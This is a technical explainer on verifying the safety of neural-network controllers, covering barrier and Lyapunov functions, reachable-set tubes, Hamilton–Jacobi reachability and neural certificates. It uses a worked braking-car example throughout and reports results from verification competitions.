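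h(next state) = h − (1 + a/b) · (distance travelled in the step).

A car coasting at 20 m/s loses 2 m of margin per step. If its margin is only 1 m, it has to brake at about 2.5 m/s² or more right away, even though it has not yet reached the parabola. The two-unit network passes this check too. It brakes fully whenever h is at most v(2.5 − 0.1v), which is at least 0.5v for speeds up to 20 m/s. When h is larger than that, a step reduces the margin by at most 0.1v, the distance covered in a tenth of a second, so the margin cannot turn negative.

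The discrete condition covers only the moments when the controller acts. This is sufficient for the car because its margin never grows during a step, so a non-negative margin at the end of a step implies a non-negative margin throughout. An aircraft that drops below its minimum height and recovers between two commands would still satisfy the condition.

### Stability and Lyapunov functions

Lyapunov functions, which are older than barrier functions, certify that a system converges to a target state. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves, so the system must approach the target. For example, a cruise controller that sets acceleration to a = 15 − v drives the speed v towards 15 m/s. Taking V = (v − 15)² gives V' = −2V, so the deviation decays to zero.

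A Lyapunov function can also prove safety, because a system that starts with V ≤ 10 can never reach a state with V > 10. But as Ames and colleagues explain, it makes every smaller region around the target invariant too, which is much more than safety requires. For a car cruising at its target speed of 15 m/s, V = 0. Braking to a standstill for an obstacle would raise V to 225, so a controller that must keep V from rising cannot let the car slow down from 15 m/s. A barrier function leaves the car free to move in any direction inside the safe set.

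Many controllers use both a barrier function and a Lyapunov function. In the combined quadratic program, the barrier condition is a hard constraint, while the Lyapunov condition can be relaxed at a penalty. A car under cruise control, for example, then holds its set speed when it can and departs from it when the safety margin gets too small.

### Barriers that may dip for a few steps

The one-step condition can reject a system whose margin dips briefly and then recovers. For example, the car's brakes might work in pulses, releasing for 0.1 s and then gripping at 5 m/s² for 0.4 s. A natural candidate is p − v²/7, which assumes average braking of 3.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, this margin falls by 2 m during the release and regains about 3.3 m while the brakes grip. The margin grows over each full cycle, but the release violates the one-step condition.

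k-inductive barriers allow for this. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use two conditions in place of one. A single step may lower h by at most ε, and any k steps in a row that begin with h ≥ 0 must leave h no lower than it was. At steps 0, k, 2k and so on, h is then non-negative, and in between it can fall by at most (k − 1)ε. The system is safe if every unsafe state has h below −(k − 1)ε.

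That last requirement is the drawback of the relaxation. With five steps per cycle and dips of 2 m, h must be below −8 m in every unsafe state, which in practice means shifting the formula to p − v²/7 − 8 and keeping 8 m of extra distance. At walking pace the car stops too soon to recover fully, so the last metre would need a slightly different formula. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), a survey of certificates built from data, describes k-inductive barriers as a way to certify systems that have no conventional barrier certificate.

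### Barriers for random disturbances

If a disturbance is random and unbounded, a barrier can limit the probability of an accident but cannot rule one out. In this case it is easier to use a score r that increases with risk. The score is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and has an expected value after one step that is never higher than its current value. The function 1 − r then replaces h.

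If the system starts with a score of r = 0.02, the probability that it ever becomes unsafe is at most 2%. Over 1,000 such runs, the starting scores add up to 20. If we freeze the score of any run that reaches 1, the expected total stays at or below 20, because the expected score never rises. Each frozen run contributes at least 1 to the total, so on average at most 20 of the 1,000 runs ever become unsafe. The general theorem is Ville's inequality. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions and compares several variants that also guarantee arrival at a target.

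Suppose the car's brakes have a 2% chance of failing completely when the controller first applies them, and otherwise work perfectly. Let the car's score be 0.02 during the approach, 1 after a failure and 0 once the brakes have gripped. The average score after the brakes come on is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02, so the condition holds.

Cao and colleagues identify a common case in which the bound is useless. If the noise follows a bell curve and the safe set is bounded, as with gusts that push a car sideways in its lane, a gust large enough to cause an accident will eventually arrive. The probability of an accident over unlimited time is therefore 1, and no valid score can start below that. Other work limits the time and lets the expected score grow slightly at each step. With a starting score of 0.001, growth of one millionth per step and ten steps per second, the bound for an hour of driving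 is 0.001 + 0.036, or 3.7%. Matching aviation's one in a billion would require growth below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step and a noise model that is accurate for extremely rare gusts.

### Where barriers break down

The most common mistake is to forget the limits of the actuators, the parts that carry out the controller's commands. The obvious barrier for the car is h = p, since p < 0 defines an accident. Its rate of change is −v, which does not depend directly on braking, so at p = 0 no control action can satisfy the condition. For this situation, Ames and colleagues present exponential control barrier functions, which also constrain the second rate of change. For the car, one version is a ≤ 0.25p − v. At 50 m and 20 m/s, this rule requires braking at 7.5 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s². The theorem is correct for a car with unlimited brakes. The parabola avoids the problem because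 its formula already includes the brake limit b.

A barrier can also be derived from the wrong equations. On a wet road with b = 3, a car braking fully at 20 m/s on the old parabola has h' = −20(1 − 3/5), so it loses 8 metres of margin per second and hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s. A bounded disturbance is easier to handle, because designers can build the worst case into h. For the downhill slope from the first section, which adds up to 0.5 m/s², the barrier becomes p − v²/9. The two-unit network still brakes fully everywhere on the new curve at speeds up to 22.5 m/s. Even if the slope pushed the car for the entire 100 m, the car could not exceed 22.4 m/s, so the proof still holds.

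Samari and colleagues observe that accurate models are often unavailable, and that existing ones tend to be either simplified or too complex to use. Wooding and colleagues use a single recorded run instead of known equations. Their method assumes noise-free data and a list of terms that includes every term in the true equations, so the engineer still has to know a good deal about the plant.

A safe system may also have no barrier of the chosen form. The search usually starts from a template, such as a polynomial of degree 4 with unknown coefficients, and *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) notes that users typically try a different template when one fails. *Closure Certificates* (2023) proves that for every degree d there is a safe system that no polynomial barrier of degree d can certify. In one dimension, this is because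 a polynomial of degree d changes sign at most d times, so it cannot separate reachable states from unsafe ones if the two alternate more often than that. The paper instead uses a function of pairs of states, which can be much simpler in form but takes more computation to find.

Without a template, however, a discrete-time system is safe if and only if some barrier exists, as Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) state in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. If the system is safe, setting h to 1 at every reachable state and to −1 elsewhere satisfies all the conditions. But defining this h requires knowing the reachable states, which was the original problem.

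In continuous time, a safe system may have no barrier with the properties that the literature usually assumes, as *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) shows. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, proves that a barrier does exist for every robustly safe differential equation, roughly one that stays safe when its equations change slightly. Ames and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary as well as sufficient when the safe set is bounded, and *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) gives an example of an unbounded safe set for which this result fails.

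More ordinary failures matter more to a reviewer. A barrier applies to a particular closed loop, so a failed check may mean only that the barrier was designed for another controller. For example, a controller that always brakes at 4.2 m/s² stops after 47.6 m when it starts at 50 m and 20 m/s, so it is safe from every initial state. It fails the check with the barrier p − v²/10 because it does not brake fully on the parabola p = v²/10, but it passes with p − v²/8.4.

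A barrier can be valid and still useless because its safe set is too small. A cautious engineer might use the wet-road formula p − v²/6 on all roads. It is sound on a dry road, but its set does not include the start at 50 m and 20 m/s, so the certificate does not cover it. Automatic searches also produce such sets, since a small set is often easier to prove invariant than a large one. Strong and colleagues therefore make the size of the safe set part of the objective. Their method learns the set and the barrier together from sampled single steps, adds an allowance for how much the system could change between samples, and takes more samples where possible to enlarge the set. They demonstrated it on systems with two state variables, the same number as the braking car.

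## Reachable sets

A reachable-set calculation doesn't require guessing the form of a function, as finding a barrier function does. It starts with a box of initial states and computes, one control step at a time, a set guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop can reach. Together these sets form a tube around all possible paths. If the tube contains no unsafe states, the system is safe for the time the tube covers.

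### Two steps for the car

This example reuses the two-unit braking network, a = max(0, v − 0.4p) − max(0, v − 0.4p + 5), and the car holds each command for half a second. Real controllers act faster, but large steps make the numbers easier to follow. The start box contains every state with p between 55 and 56 m and v between 19 and 20 m/s.

The first step is to bound the network's output over the whole box. The sum v − 0.4p lies between 19 − 22.4 = −3.4 and 20 − 22 = −2. The first unit therefore outputs zero and the second outputs 1.6 to 3, so the car brakes at 1.6 to 3 m/s².

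The second step is to compute where the box ends up after half a second. At constant acceleration a, the speed changes by 0.5a and the distance falls by 0.5v + 0.125a. The new speed is at least 19 − 1.5 = 17.5 m/s and at most 20 − 0.8 = 19.2 m/s. The new distance is at least 55 − 10 + 0.2 = 45.2 m and at most 56 − 9.5 + 0.375, or about 46.9 m.

The second step starts from this new box, where v − 0.4p lies between −1.25 and 1.12. Bounding the two units separately gives an output between −6.12 and −2.63, although this network's output is never below −5. A method that accounts for both units receiving the same sum finds the true range, −5 to −3.75. Moving the box again gives speeds from 15 to 17.3 m/s and distances from 36.1 to 38.8 m. The distance only shrinks during a step, so no car from the start box comes closer than 36 m in the first second.

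The car's equations can be solved exactly over each step, but those of most plants cannot. For those plants, tools such as CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach approximate the motion by a polynomial and add an interval wide enough to cover the polynomial's error.

### Why the tube swells

After one second, the actual speeds of cars that start in this box are between 15.65 and 16.2 m/s. The spread in speed has narrowed from 1 m/s to 0.55 m/s because the network brakes harder for faster cars. The computed spread has grown to 2.3 m/s because the calculation combined the slowest speed with the hardest braking, which the network commands only for the fastest and nearest car. Each new box also discards the information about which speeds go with which distances, so the next step includes combinations that no car can have.

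Engineers call this build-up the wrapping effect. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) explains that it leads to overly conservative bounds over long time horizons, and that a network in the loop makes it worse. Seven steps later, at 4.5 seconds, the computed box for the car runs from 16 m in front of the obstacle to half a metre behind it, so the calculation can't rule out a crash. Cars simulated from the four corners of the start box all stop 10 to 11 m short of the obstacle.

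One remedy is to replace the box with a shape whose sloping sides can show that faster cars are nearer. The adaptive-polytope method adjusts the shape at each step to fit the closed loop. Another remedy is to draw a box only at the final step. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) does this when tracing unsafe states back in time, but it requires solving a more complex problem.

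The simplest remedy is to split the start box, run each piece separately and take the union of the results. If we split the car's speeds into 19–19.5 and 19.5–20 m/s, the computed speeds after one step run from 17.75 to 18.95 m/s, a spread of 1.2 instead of 1.7. The true spread is 0.7, so one split halves the excess. *OVERT* (2021) points out that the pieces can run in parallel because they are independent. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables split. Ten slices per state variable make 100 boxes for the car and 10¹² for a quadrotor with twelve variables, so tools split only the variables that matter most.

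### What the reviewer sees

The result is a picture, which for the cruise-control benchmark shows two bands over time, one for the gap between the cars and one for the required gap. The property holds if the bands never touch. A reviewer who trusts the tool that drew them can check this at a glance.

The picture covers only the time span that was computed. A car coasting at 20 m/s toward an obstacle 100 m away is still 2 m short of it after 4.9 seconds, so a 4.9-second tube for a controller that never brakes is correct and looks safe. If a later set fits entirely inside an earlier one, the guarantee holds for unlimited time, as with an invariant set, but wrapping often prevents this.

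That example also shows that a plot can leave out important information, since a graph of distance alone does not show speed. Plots of larger systems can leave out more. The quadrotor plots in the competition report show altitude, which is what the claim is about, but not the other eleven variables, which include sideways drift and tilt. Twelve variables make 66 possible pairs, and even two-dimensional plots of all 66 could miss a relation among three variables. The spacecraft-docking benchmark limits the craft's speed according to its distance, which involves all four state variables. JuliaReach's developers note that they cannot draw this limit in their plot. A reviewer therefore has to rely on the tool's result.

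### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP gives the best public view of what these calculations can handle. In the 2026 edition, Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The plants have up to 12 state variables, and no network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The table shows selected results, with computing times in seconds.

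| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered (control steps) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.5 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s (20) | unknown | verified, 67 | verified, 825 |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s (30) | verified, 412 | verified, 135 | not verified |
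| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s (30) | verified, 2.3 | verified, 22 | verified, 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | verified, 33 | verified, 3,466 | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s (500) | smaller start box only, 227 | unknown | no result |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. CORA handled the twelve-variable quadrotor in half a minute, while CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only from a start box a hundred times narrower in each direction. The cart-pole, a cart that balances an upright pole, has only four variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 s, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA verified it only after shrinking every side of the start box to 40% of its length, which leaves less than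 3% of the volume.

No tool has verified docking from the full box of starting states. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the task's nonlinear speed limit, but that can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable tube grew uncontrollably regardless of the limit. JuliaReach verified docking with half the range of starting speeds.

The most encouraging result is for robot navigation. Both rows use the same task, but the second network was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA needed 2.3 seconds for this network and 412 for the other. Developers can therefore make a controller much faster to verify by training it on sets.

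immrax does not appear in the table because it treats the network as acting continuously, with no held commands. It verified cruise control in 0.12 seconds, but found that the single-pendulum controller fails, although the other three tools verified it with held commands. Both verdicts can be right, because they concern different closed loops. A reviewer should check which one the real system resembles.

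Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved cases has hardly changed since 2025. The main gain was speed in JuliaReach, whose time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

A forward tube is computed for one controller, while Hamilton–Jacobi reachability considers every controller that the actuators allow. It finds the states from which at least one of them can avoid an accident whatever the disturbance does. Let g be a margin that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at unsafe ones, such as g = p for the car. The problem is then a game in which the controller maximizes the lowest future value of g and the disturbance minimizes it. The value function V(τ, x) is the lowest value of g over the next τ seconds, starting from state x, when both play optimally.

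The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, from which the disturbance can force an accident within τ seconds. All other states make up the largest set that any controller can keep safe for that long.

For the car without disturbances, the best strategy is full braking. At 20 m/s, V is p − 17.5 with one second to go, p − 30 with two, and p − 40 with four or more, because by then the car has stopped. V has then settled at p − v²/10, the barrier function from the previous section, so no controller could have a larger safe set than the one bounded by this parabola. With the downhill slope as the disturbance, V settles at the other barrier from that section, p − v²/9. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) relies only on the settled value function, because it covers unlimited time.

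To compute V, a program lays a grid over the states and begins with V = g at τ = 0. It then lengthens the horizon in small steps. The new value at each grid point is the smaller of two numbers: the margin g there, and the old value at the state the system would reach a moment later if both sides chose their best moves. In the limit of very small steps, this rule becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation,

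max{∂V/∂τ − H, V − g} = 0,

where H = max over actions u of the min over disturbances d of ∇V · f(x, u, d). H is the rate at which V changes along the path under best play. For the settled car function it is zero, since full braking keeps the margin constant.

The solution also provides a controller, since the action that attains the maximum in H is the safest one available. A filter can switch to this controller when V reaches zero.

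Memory limits grid methods to systems with few dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, the car, with two state variables, needs 10,000 cells, or 40 kB at four bytes each. Six state variables need 10¹² cells, about 4 TB, and twelve need 10²⁴. Exact methods can handle more dimensions only when the plant splits into self-contained parts. A grid solution is also an approximation, and Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) note in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* that it is hard to predict how fine the grid must be.

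### Neural value functions and their errors

DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) replaces the grid with a neural network that takes the state and the time as inputs. Training evaluates the left side of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation at random points and adjusts the network to bring it closer to zero. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the computing resources needed depend mainly on how complicated the value function is, and much less on the number of state variables. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains such networks for systems with up to 13 state variables. The networks have under a million weights and fit in a few megabytes.

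The learned function V̂ never satisfies the equation exactly. The residual is the amount by which ∂V̂/∂τ − H differs from zero. A positive residual is dangerous because it can push V̂ above the true value and make an unsafe state look safe. Givens and colleagues prove that if the residual is at most δ everywhere and V̂ never exceeds g, then V̂ is too high by at most δτ, since an error in the rate can add up for only τ seconds. For the car, a residual of at most 0.3 m/s over a 4-second horizon means V̂ is too high by at most 1.2 m. A reviewer who treats every state with V̂ ≤ 1.2 m as unsafe will therefore miss no unsafe states.

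ConDR's network architecture guarantees V̂ ≤ g, and its training pushes the residual slightly below zero. Without a term to stop training from pushing the residual too low, the resulting network labelled every state unsafe. This labelling is sound but useless, and a filter based on it crashed in 35% of simulated runs.

With that term, the results are better than DeepReach's. In a simulated aircraft chase with three state variables, starting from states that a grid solution had confirmed as safe, 17.8% of runs ended in a collision without a filter, 4.6% with DeepReach's filter and none with ConDR's. On a 13-variable quadrotor the figures were 8.5%, 8.1% and 5.2%. Nobody can compute the true safe set for the quadrotor, so some of those runs may have started from states where no controller could have prevented a collision.

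The theorem requires a bound on the residual everywhere, but Givens and colleagues only sample the residual. They use 200,000 random points to choose a δ that, with 99.9% confidence, bounds it on 99% of the sampled domain. They state that this is not a formal certificate. The remaining 1% could contain a region like the narrow band of speeds where the five-unit braking network fails.

Solanki and colleagues prove the bound everywhere. They give the equation and the network to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once, and it searches for any state and time where the residual is too large. If there is none, the learned function is within a known distance of the true one, above or below. If the solver finds a counterexample, they train further near it and try again. Their demonstration system has a position and a speed,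 like the braking car, and the network has 16 hidden units. The solver certified an error bound of 0.30 after 23 minutes. It refuted 0.27 in another 22 seconds, certified it after retraining, and later certified 0.243. An attempt to reduce the bound by another 10% failed. The checks took nearly three hours in total, and Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that the solver limits the size of the network.

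Other verifiers can handle larger networks. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) certifies residual bounds for networks with 400 hidden units. Its larger networks generally had tighter bounds but took longer to verify. Certification remains difficult for plants with many state variables, which are the plants that need a neural value function.

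## Neural networks as certificates

A neural value function has to solve an equation, and every error in the solution reduces the reviewer's margin. A neural barrier function is easier to learn because it only has to satisfy the three barrier conditions, which many different functions do. Engineers therefore train a second network to serve as h, alongside the one that controls the car.

The older choice for h is a polynomial. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that the standard search for polynomial barriers generally requires the plant's equations to be polynomial, and that the engineer has to choose the barrier's terms carefully. Low-degree polynomials also fail to capture some safe sets. One of the paper's test systems has two state variables and equations of degree two, but earlier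 researchers reported that the standard search finds no barrier for it below degree 6. A degree-6 polynomial has 28 coefficients for two state variables but 18,564 for twelve. A network can be made more flexible by adding one unit at a time, and its boundary can bend wherever the safe set does. Using a network also allows the plant's equations to contain sines or exponentials.

### The train-and-check loop

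Most developers find a neural barrier with the guess-and-check loop that Abate describes, in which a training program makes the guesses. The loop for the braking car runs as follows.

1. The program samples a few thousand pairs of distance and speed and marks which are initial states and which are unsafe.
2. It trains the network on violations of the barrier conditions. Each condition becomes a penalty that is zero where the condition holds and grows with the violation. An unsafe state where the network outputs 0.4 adds to the penalty, and one where it outputs −2 does not.
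3. A verifier searches the whole range of states for a violation.
4. If the verifier finds one, the program adds that state to the sample and goes back to step 2. If the verifier proves that there is none, the network is a certificate.

Suppose the first round produces

h = p − v − 2·max(0, v − 10).

Its boundary meets the parabola p = v²/10 at 0, 10 and 20 m/s and lies above it in between, and h has the right sign at every initial and unsafe state. But consider a car 8 m from the obstacle at 8 m/s, which is on the boundary. Full braking gives h' = −8 + 5 = −3, so the car leaves the set. It would still stop with 1.6 m to spare, so the state is harmless, but the set is not invariant and the proof fails. The boundary has to rise more steeply with speed. The same thing happens near 18 m/s. After training on such states, a later round might produce

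h = p − max(0, v) − max(0, v − 5) − max(0, v − 10) − max(0, v − 15).

This four-unit network is a valid certificate for the two-unit braking network. At 20 m/s it equals p − 50, so it is never negative at an initial state. On its boundary the braking network always brakes fully, so h' = 5k − v when k units are active. This is never negative because the second unit switches on at 5 m/s, the third at 10 m/s and the fourth at 15 m/s.

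This makes the network somewhat conservative. It rejects a car 45 m away at 20 m/s, even though the car could stop in 40 m. Using twenty units, spaced 1 m/s apart, would lower the boundary at 20 m/s from 50 m to 42 m but give the verifier more pieces to check.

Vertovec and colleagues first train the network to tell safe states from unsafe ones and only then add the condition on h'. They penalise the worst unsafe samples more heavily and require a margin on both sides of the boundary. They still call the procedure "somewhat heuristic".

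Nothing guarantees that the loop ends. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested FOSSIL, a tool that runs this loop, on 13 systems. They allowed up to 1,000 training passes per round. On eight systems it needed one or two rounds on average. On a linear system with eight state variables it averaged 17 rounds, and two of ten runs from different random starts failed. With six variables, three of ten runs failed.

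If the budget runs out before a certificate is found, the cause may be an unlucky initialization, a network with too few units, a verifier that is too slow, or an unsafe system. The developer can try another initialization or a larger network, but has no certificate in the meantime. The existing network satisfies the conditions at every sampled state, but that is only a test result.

### Why exact checking is hard

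Even the conditions on initial and unsafe states, which involve no motion, are hard to check exactly for a ReLU network. Deciding whether some input in a box violates such a condition is NP-complete, which means that a proposed violation is easy to confirm, but finding one is at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list is satisfied.

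The second part holds because a ReLU network can encode the puzzle. Each input lies between 0 (false) and 1 (true), so 1 − x computes "not x", and 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) computes "x or y". If m clauses have the values c₁ to c_m, then max(0, c₁ + … + c_m − (m − 1)) equals 1 only if every clause equals 1. Fractional inputs can make every clause equal 1 even when the puzzle has no solution, so the network subtracts max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Its output can then reach 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a method that does.

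The difficulty comes from the number of possible on/off patterns, which is up to 2ᴺ for N units. In most networks, far fewer occur. The car's certificate has four units and 16 conceivable patterns, but only four occur at positive speeds, because any speed high enough to activate the last unit also activates the others.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

The most direct check is to have an SMT solver search for a violation, as Solanki and colleagues did for value functions. For the car, the solver searches for numbers p and v with v between 0 and 20, h = 0 and h' < 0.

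*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) explains how far a solver's answer can be trusted. If the plant's equations are polynomial, the solver Z3 is sound and complete. If they contain sines or exponentials, developers use dReal, which allows a small numerical tolerance. When dReal reports no solution, this proves that none exists. When it reports a solution, that solution may exist only because of the tolerance, so the certificate remains undecided.

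Solvers are slow on larger networks. Vertovec and colleagues ran the solver dReal on four networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. It verified two networks with two layers of 64 units in 11 and 30 minutes, but timed out on a third network of the same size and on one with 512 units.

### What a kink does to the derivative condition

The barrier condition on h' uses the slope of h, but a ReLU unit has no slope at the point where it switches on. Machine-learning software commonly sets the slope there to zero. During training this does no harm, because almost no sample falls exactly on a kink. In a proof it can be fatal. The network

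h = max(0, p) − max(0, −p)

is just another way of writing h = p. At p = 0 both units are at their kink, so the convention gives a slope of zero and hence h' = 0. The boundary condition then appears to hold for a car that never brakes and drives through the obstacle. Ren and colleagues criticise earlier verifiers for relying on an assumption of this kind.

Ren and colleagues' own condition avoids slopes at kinks. A ReLU network divides the state space into regions with flat sides, and h is linear with a fixed slope inside each region. They prove that, under mild regularity assumptions, the set h ≥ 0 is invariant if and only if every region that the boundary properly crosses or runs along passes the check with its own slope, including at the region's edges. In the example, both regions have slope 1, so h' = −v and the check fails, as it should. For the car's valid certificate, the boundary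 crosses four regions. At 10 m/s, where two of them meet, one gives h' = 0 and the other gives h' = 5, so both pass.

### Region by region

The program verifies the certificate by following its boundary from region to region. It starts with one state where h > 0 and one where h < 0, and halves the distance between them until it locates the boundary. It identifies the region there, finds which sides the boundary crosses, and moves through them into neighbouring regions until it finds no new ones. This search covers the whole boundary only if the boundary is connected. In each region, the program first looks for a violation by numerical optimisation, which is quick and can prove the certificate wrong. If it finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists. For linear plants, the optimisation alone is exact.

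Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates, proving some valid and the rest invalid. To their knowledge, no earlier method could prove a ReLU barrier invalid, so a failed check left developers unsure whether the network or the verifier was at fault. The table compares some of the times with those of a 2023 method that also avoids assumptions about slopes at kinks.

| System | State variables | Hidden units | Ren and colleagues | Earlier method |
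|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 32 | 4 s | 24 s |
| Arch3 | 2 | 96 + 96 | 13 min | 27 min, undecided |
| Complex | 3 | 96 + 96 | 5.5 h | out of memory |
| Linear4d | 4 | 24 + 24 | 6.3 h | out of memory |
| Decay | 6 | 12 + 12 | 8.6 h | out of memory |

Exactly checking a 24-unit network on a six-variable system took about 40 times as long as checking a 192-unit network on a two-variable system. More state variables create more regions along the boundary, so exact checking is practical for small certificates on small systems.

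### Bounds and splitting

Linear bound propagation is faster than checking each region but not exact. It bounds the condition over whole patches of states and splits the inconclusive patches, as the program of Li and colleagues does.

For the car, take the boundary states between 0 and 10 m/s, where h' = 5k − v and k is 1 or 2. The crudest bound combines the smallest k with the highest speed and gives 5 − 10 = −5, which is too low to prove that h' is never negative. If we cut the range at 5 m/s, k is 1 in the lower half and 2 in the upper half, and the bound is zero in both, which is enough for the proof. But a bound of exactly zero leaves no room for rounding errors, and a program that allows for them could keep cutting forever. This is one reason to train with a margin.

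Linear bounds are tighter than this crude one because they account for how quantities vary together. The program encloses each unit's curve between two straight lines over the patch and carries the lines through the layers, so the final bound is a linear function of the state. Vertovec and colleagues extend the method from the network's output to its slopes, the plant's equations, and the products in h'. A linear function takes its lowest value over a patch at a corner, so the program only has to evaluate the bound at the corners. The patches are triangles for two state variables and tetrahedra for three, and the program cuts each inconclusive one across its longest edge. Upper bounds can prove that a patch contains a violation.

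The method verified all six test networks, on systems with two to four state variables, using a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. Verification took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds for the two networks that took dReal 11 and 30 minutes, and under two and a half minutes for the 512-unit network. The hardest case had only 128 units but needed three million patches and 36 minutes. These times exclude training. Splitting also becomes computationally demanding as state variables are added, and the tests included no system with more than four.

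Vertovec and colleagues verify a control barrier function, which does not prove that a particular neural controller chooses safe actions. To ensure safe actions, developers have to either add a filter or include the controller's network in the verified condition, in which case the verifier must bound two networks.

### Training that ends in a proof

Kranzlmüller and colleagues train on sets of states, which removes the need for a separate verifier. In every pass, the program splits the state space, discards the pieces where the network cannot be zero, and encloses the rest, which contain the whole boundary. It then computes an upper bound on the violation on each enclosed piece. The training error is the sum of these bounds and similar ones for the initial and unsafe states, so an error of zero rules out a violation anywhere.

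All ten runs succeeded on each of the 13 systems, which have two to nine state variables, and average times ranged from half a second to 19 seconds. On the eight-variable system where FOSSIL averaged 48 seconds, these runs averaged one second. FOSSIL was faster on four systems, including one with exponential terms, where it took 0.1 seconds compared with 19.

The perfect record also depends on choosing the right network for each system. On a linear system with four state variables, a single-layer linear network succeeded every time, while the deepest of three designs succeeded in only 30 to 50% of runs. On the exponential system, the single-layer network never succeeded. A linear layer computes only a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, so the certificate for the four-variable system is a one-line formula.

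### Thousands of state variables

Alavi and colleagues reach far larger systems by assuming that the plant is monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. Road traffic is an example, since more cars on a motorway now never lead to fewer cars later. They train a certificate that is monotone by construction and scores the risk of a state, then divide the states into cells and check the corners of each. If the corner with the largest values leads to a state with an acceptable score, so does every other state in the cell, because none of them can lead to a state with larger values. A simulator is enough for these checks, even if the plant's equations are unknown.

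Alavi and colleagues used this method to certify a traffic network with 1,000 state variables in nine minutes and a network of oscillators modelled on a power grid, with 13,659 state variables, in 13 minutes. On a standard ecological model with only three variables, two competing methods failed to converge within 12 hours. Alavi and colleagues' method can also fail, and the program returns "FAIL" when it reaches its limit for refining the cells.

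The results depend on monotonicity, which an engineer has to justify from the physics because the simulator runs do not establish it. The braking car is not monotone. Of two cars at the same speed, the nearer one brakes harder, so a moment later it is nearer but slower, and neither car has the advantage in both distance and speed. Any controller that brakes harder at shorter distances breaks the order in this way. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system fits inside a larger monotone one, but such constructions usually track upper and lower bounds separately, and the gap between them can grow, as the boxes in a reachable-set calculation do.

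### A public benchmark

Developers time their own tools on their own networks, so independent comparisons are useful. The main one is VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks. The 2025 edition had 25 benchmarks and seven ranked tools, all run on rented computers of equal cost (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner was alpha-beta-CROWN, which Li and colleagues use to verify controllers.

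One benchmark, cersyve, consists of neural certificates for control systems. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, while an image classifier in the same competition has 138 million parameters. Cersyve was placed in the main track because at least half of the participants voted for it, and five of the seven tools entered it. One of them, SobolBox, works by sampling, and its developer acknowledges that finding no violation does not prove that none exists. A reviewer given a "verified" result by a competition tool should therefore ask which tool produced it.

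A correct result earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no competitor finds a counterexample.

Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, comes closer to a full control loop. It combines a neural controller for a simplified quadrotor with a neural Lyapunov function and has six inputs. It replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that the tools don't have to handle other kinds of function. A proof on this benchmark therefore applies to the imitating network, and it extends to the original equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

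### One black box or two

A sceptical reviewer could object that the certificate, like the controller, is a network she cannot read, so it will not reassure her if she distrusts trained weights.

The controller network and the barrier network have different roles. Nobody can state in advance every property that a good controller should have, but every barrier function needs to meet only the same three conditions. How training produced the barrier's weights does not matter, just as the user of a certifying algorithm need not know how it found its certificate. A reviewer who understands why the three conditions imply safety understands the whole argument, whatever the weights are.

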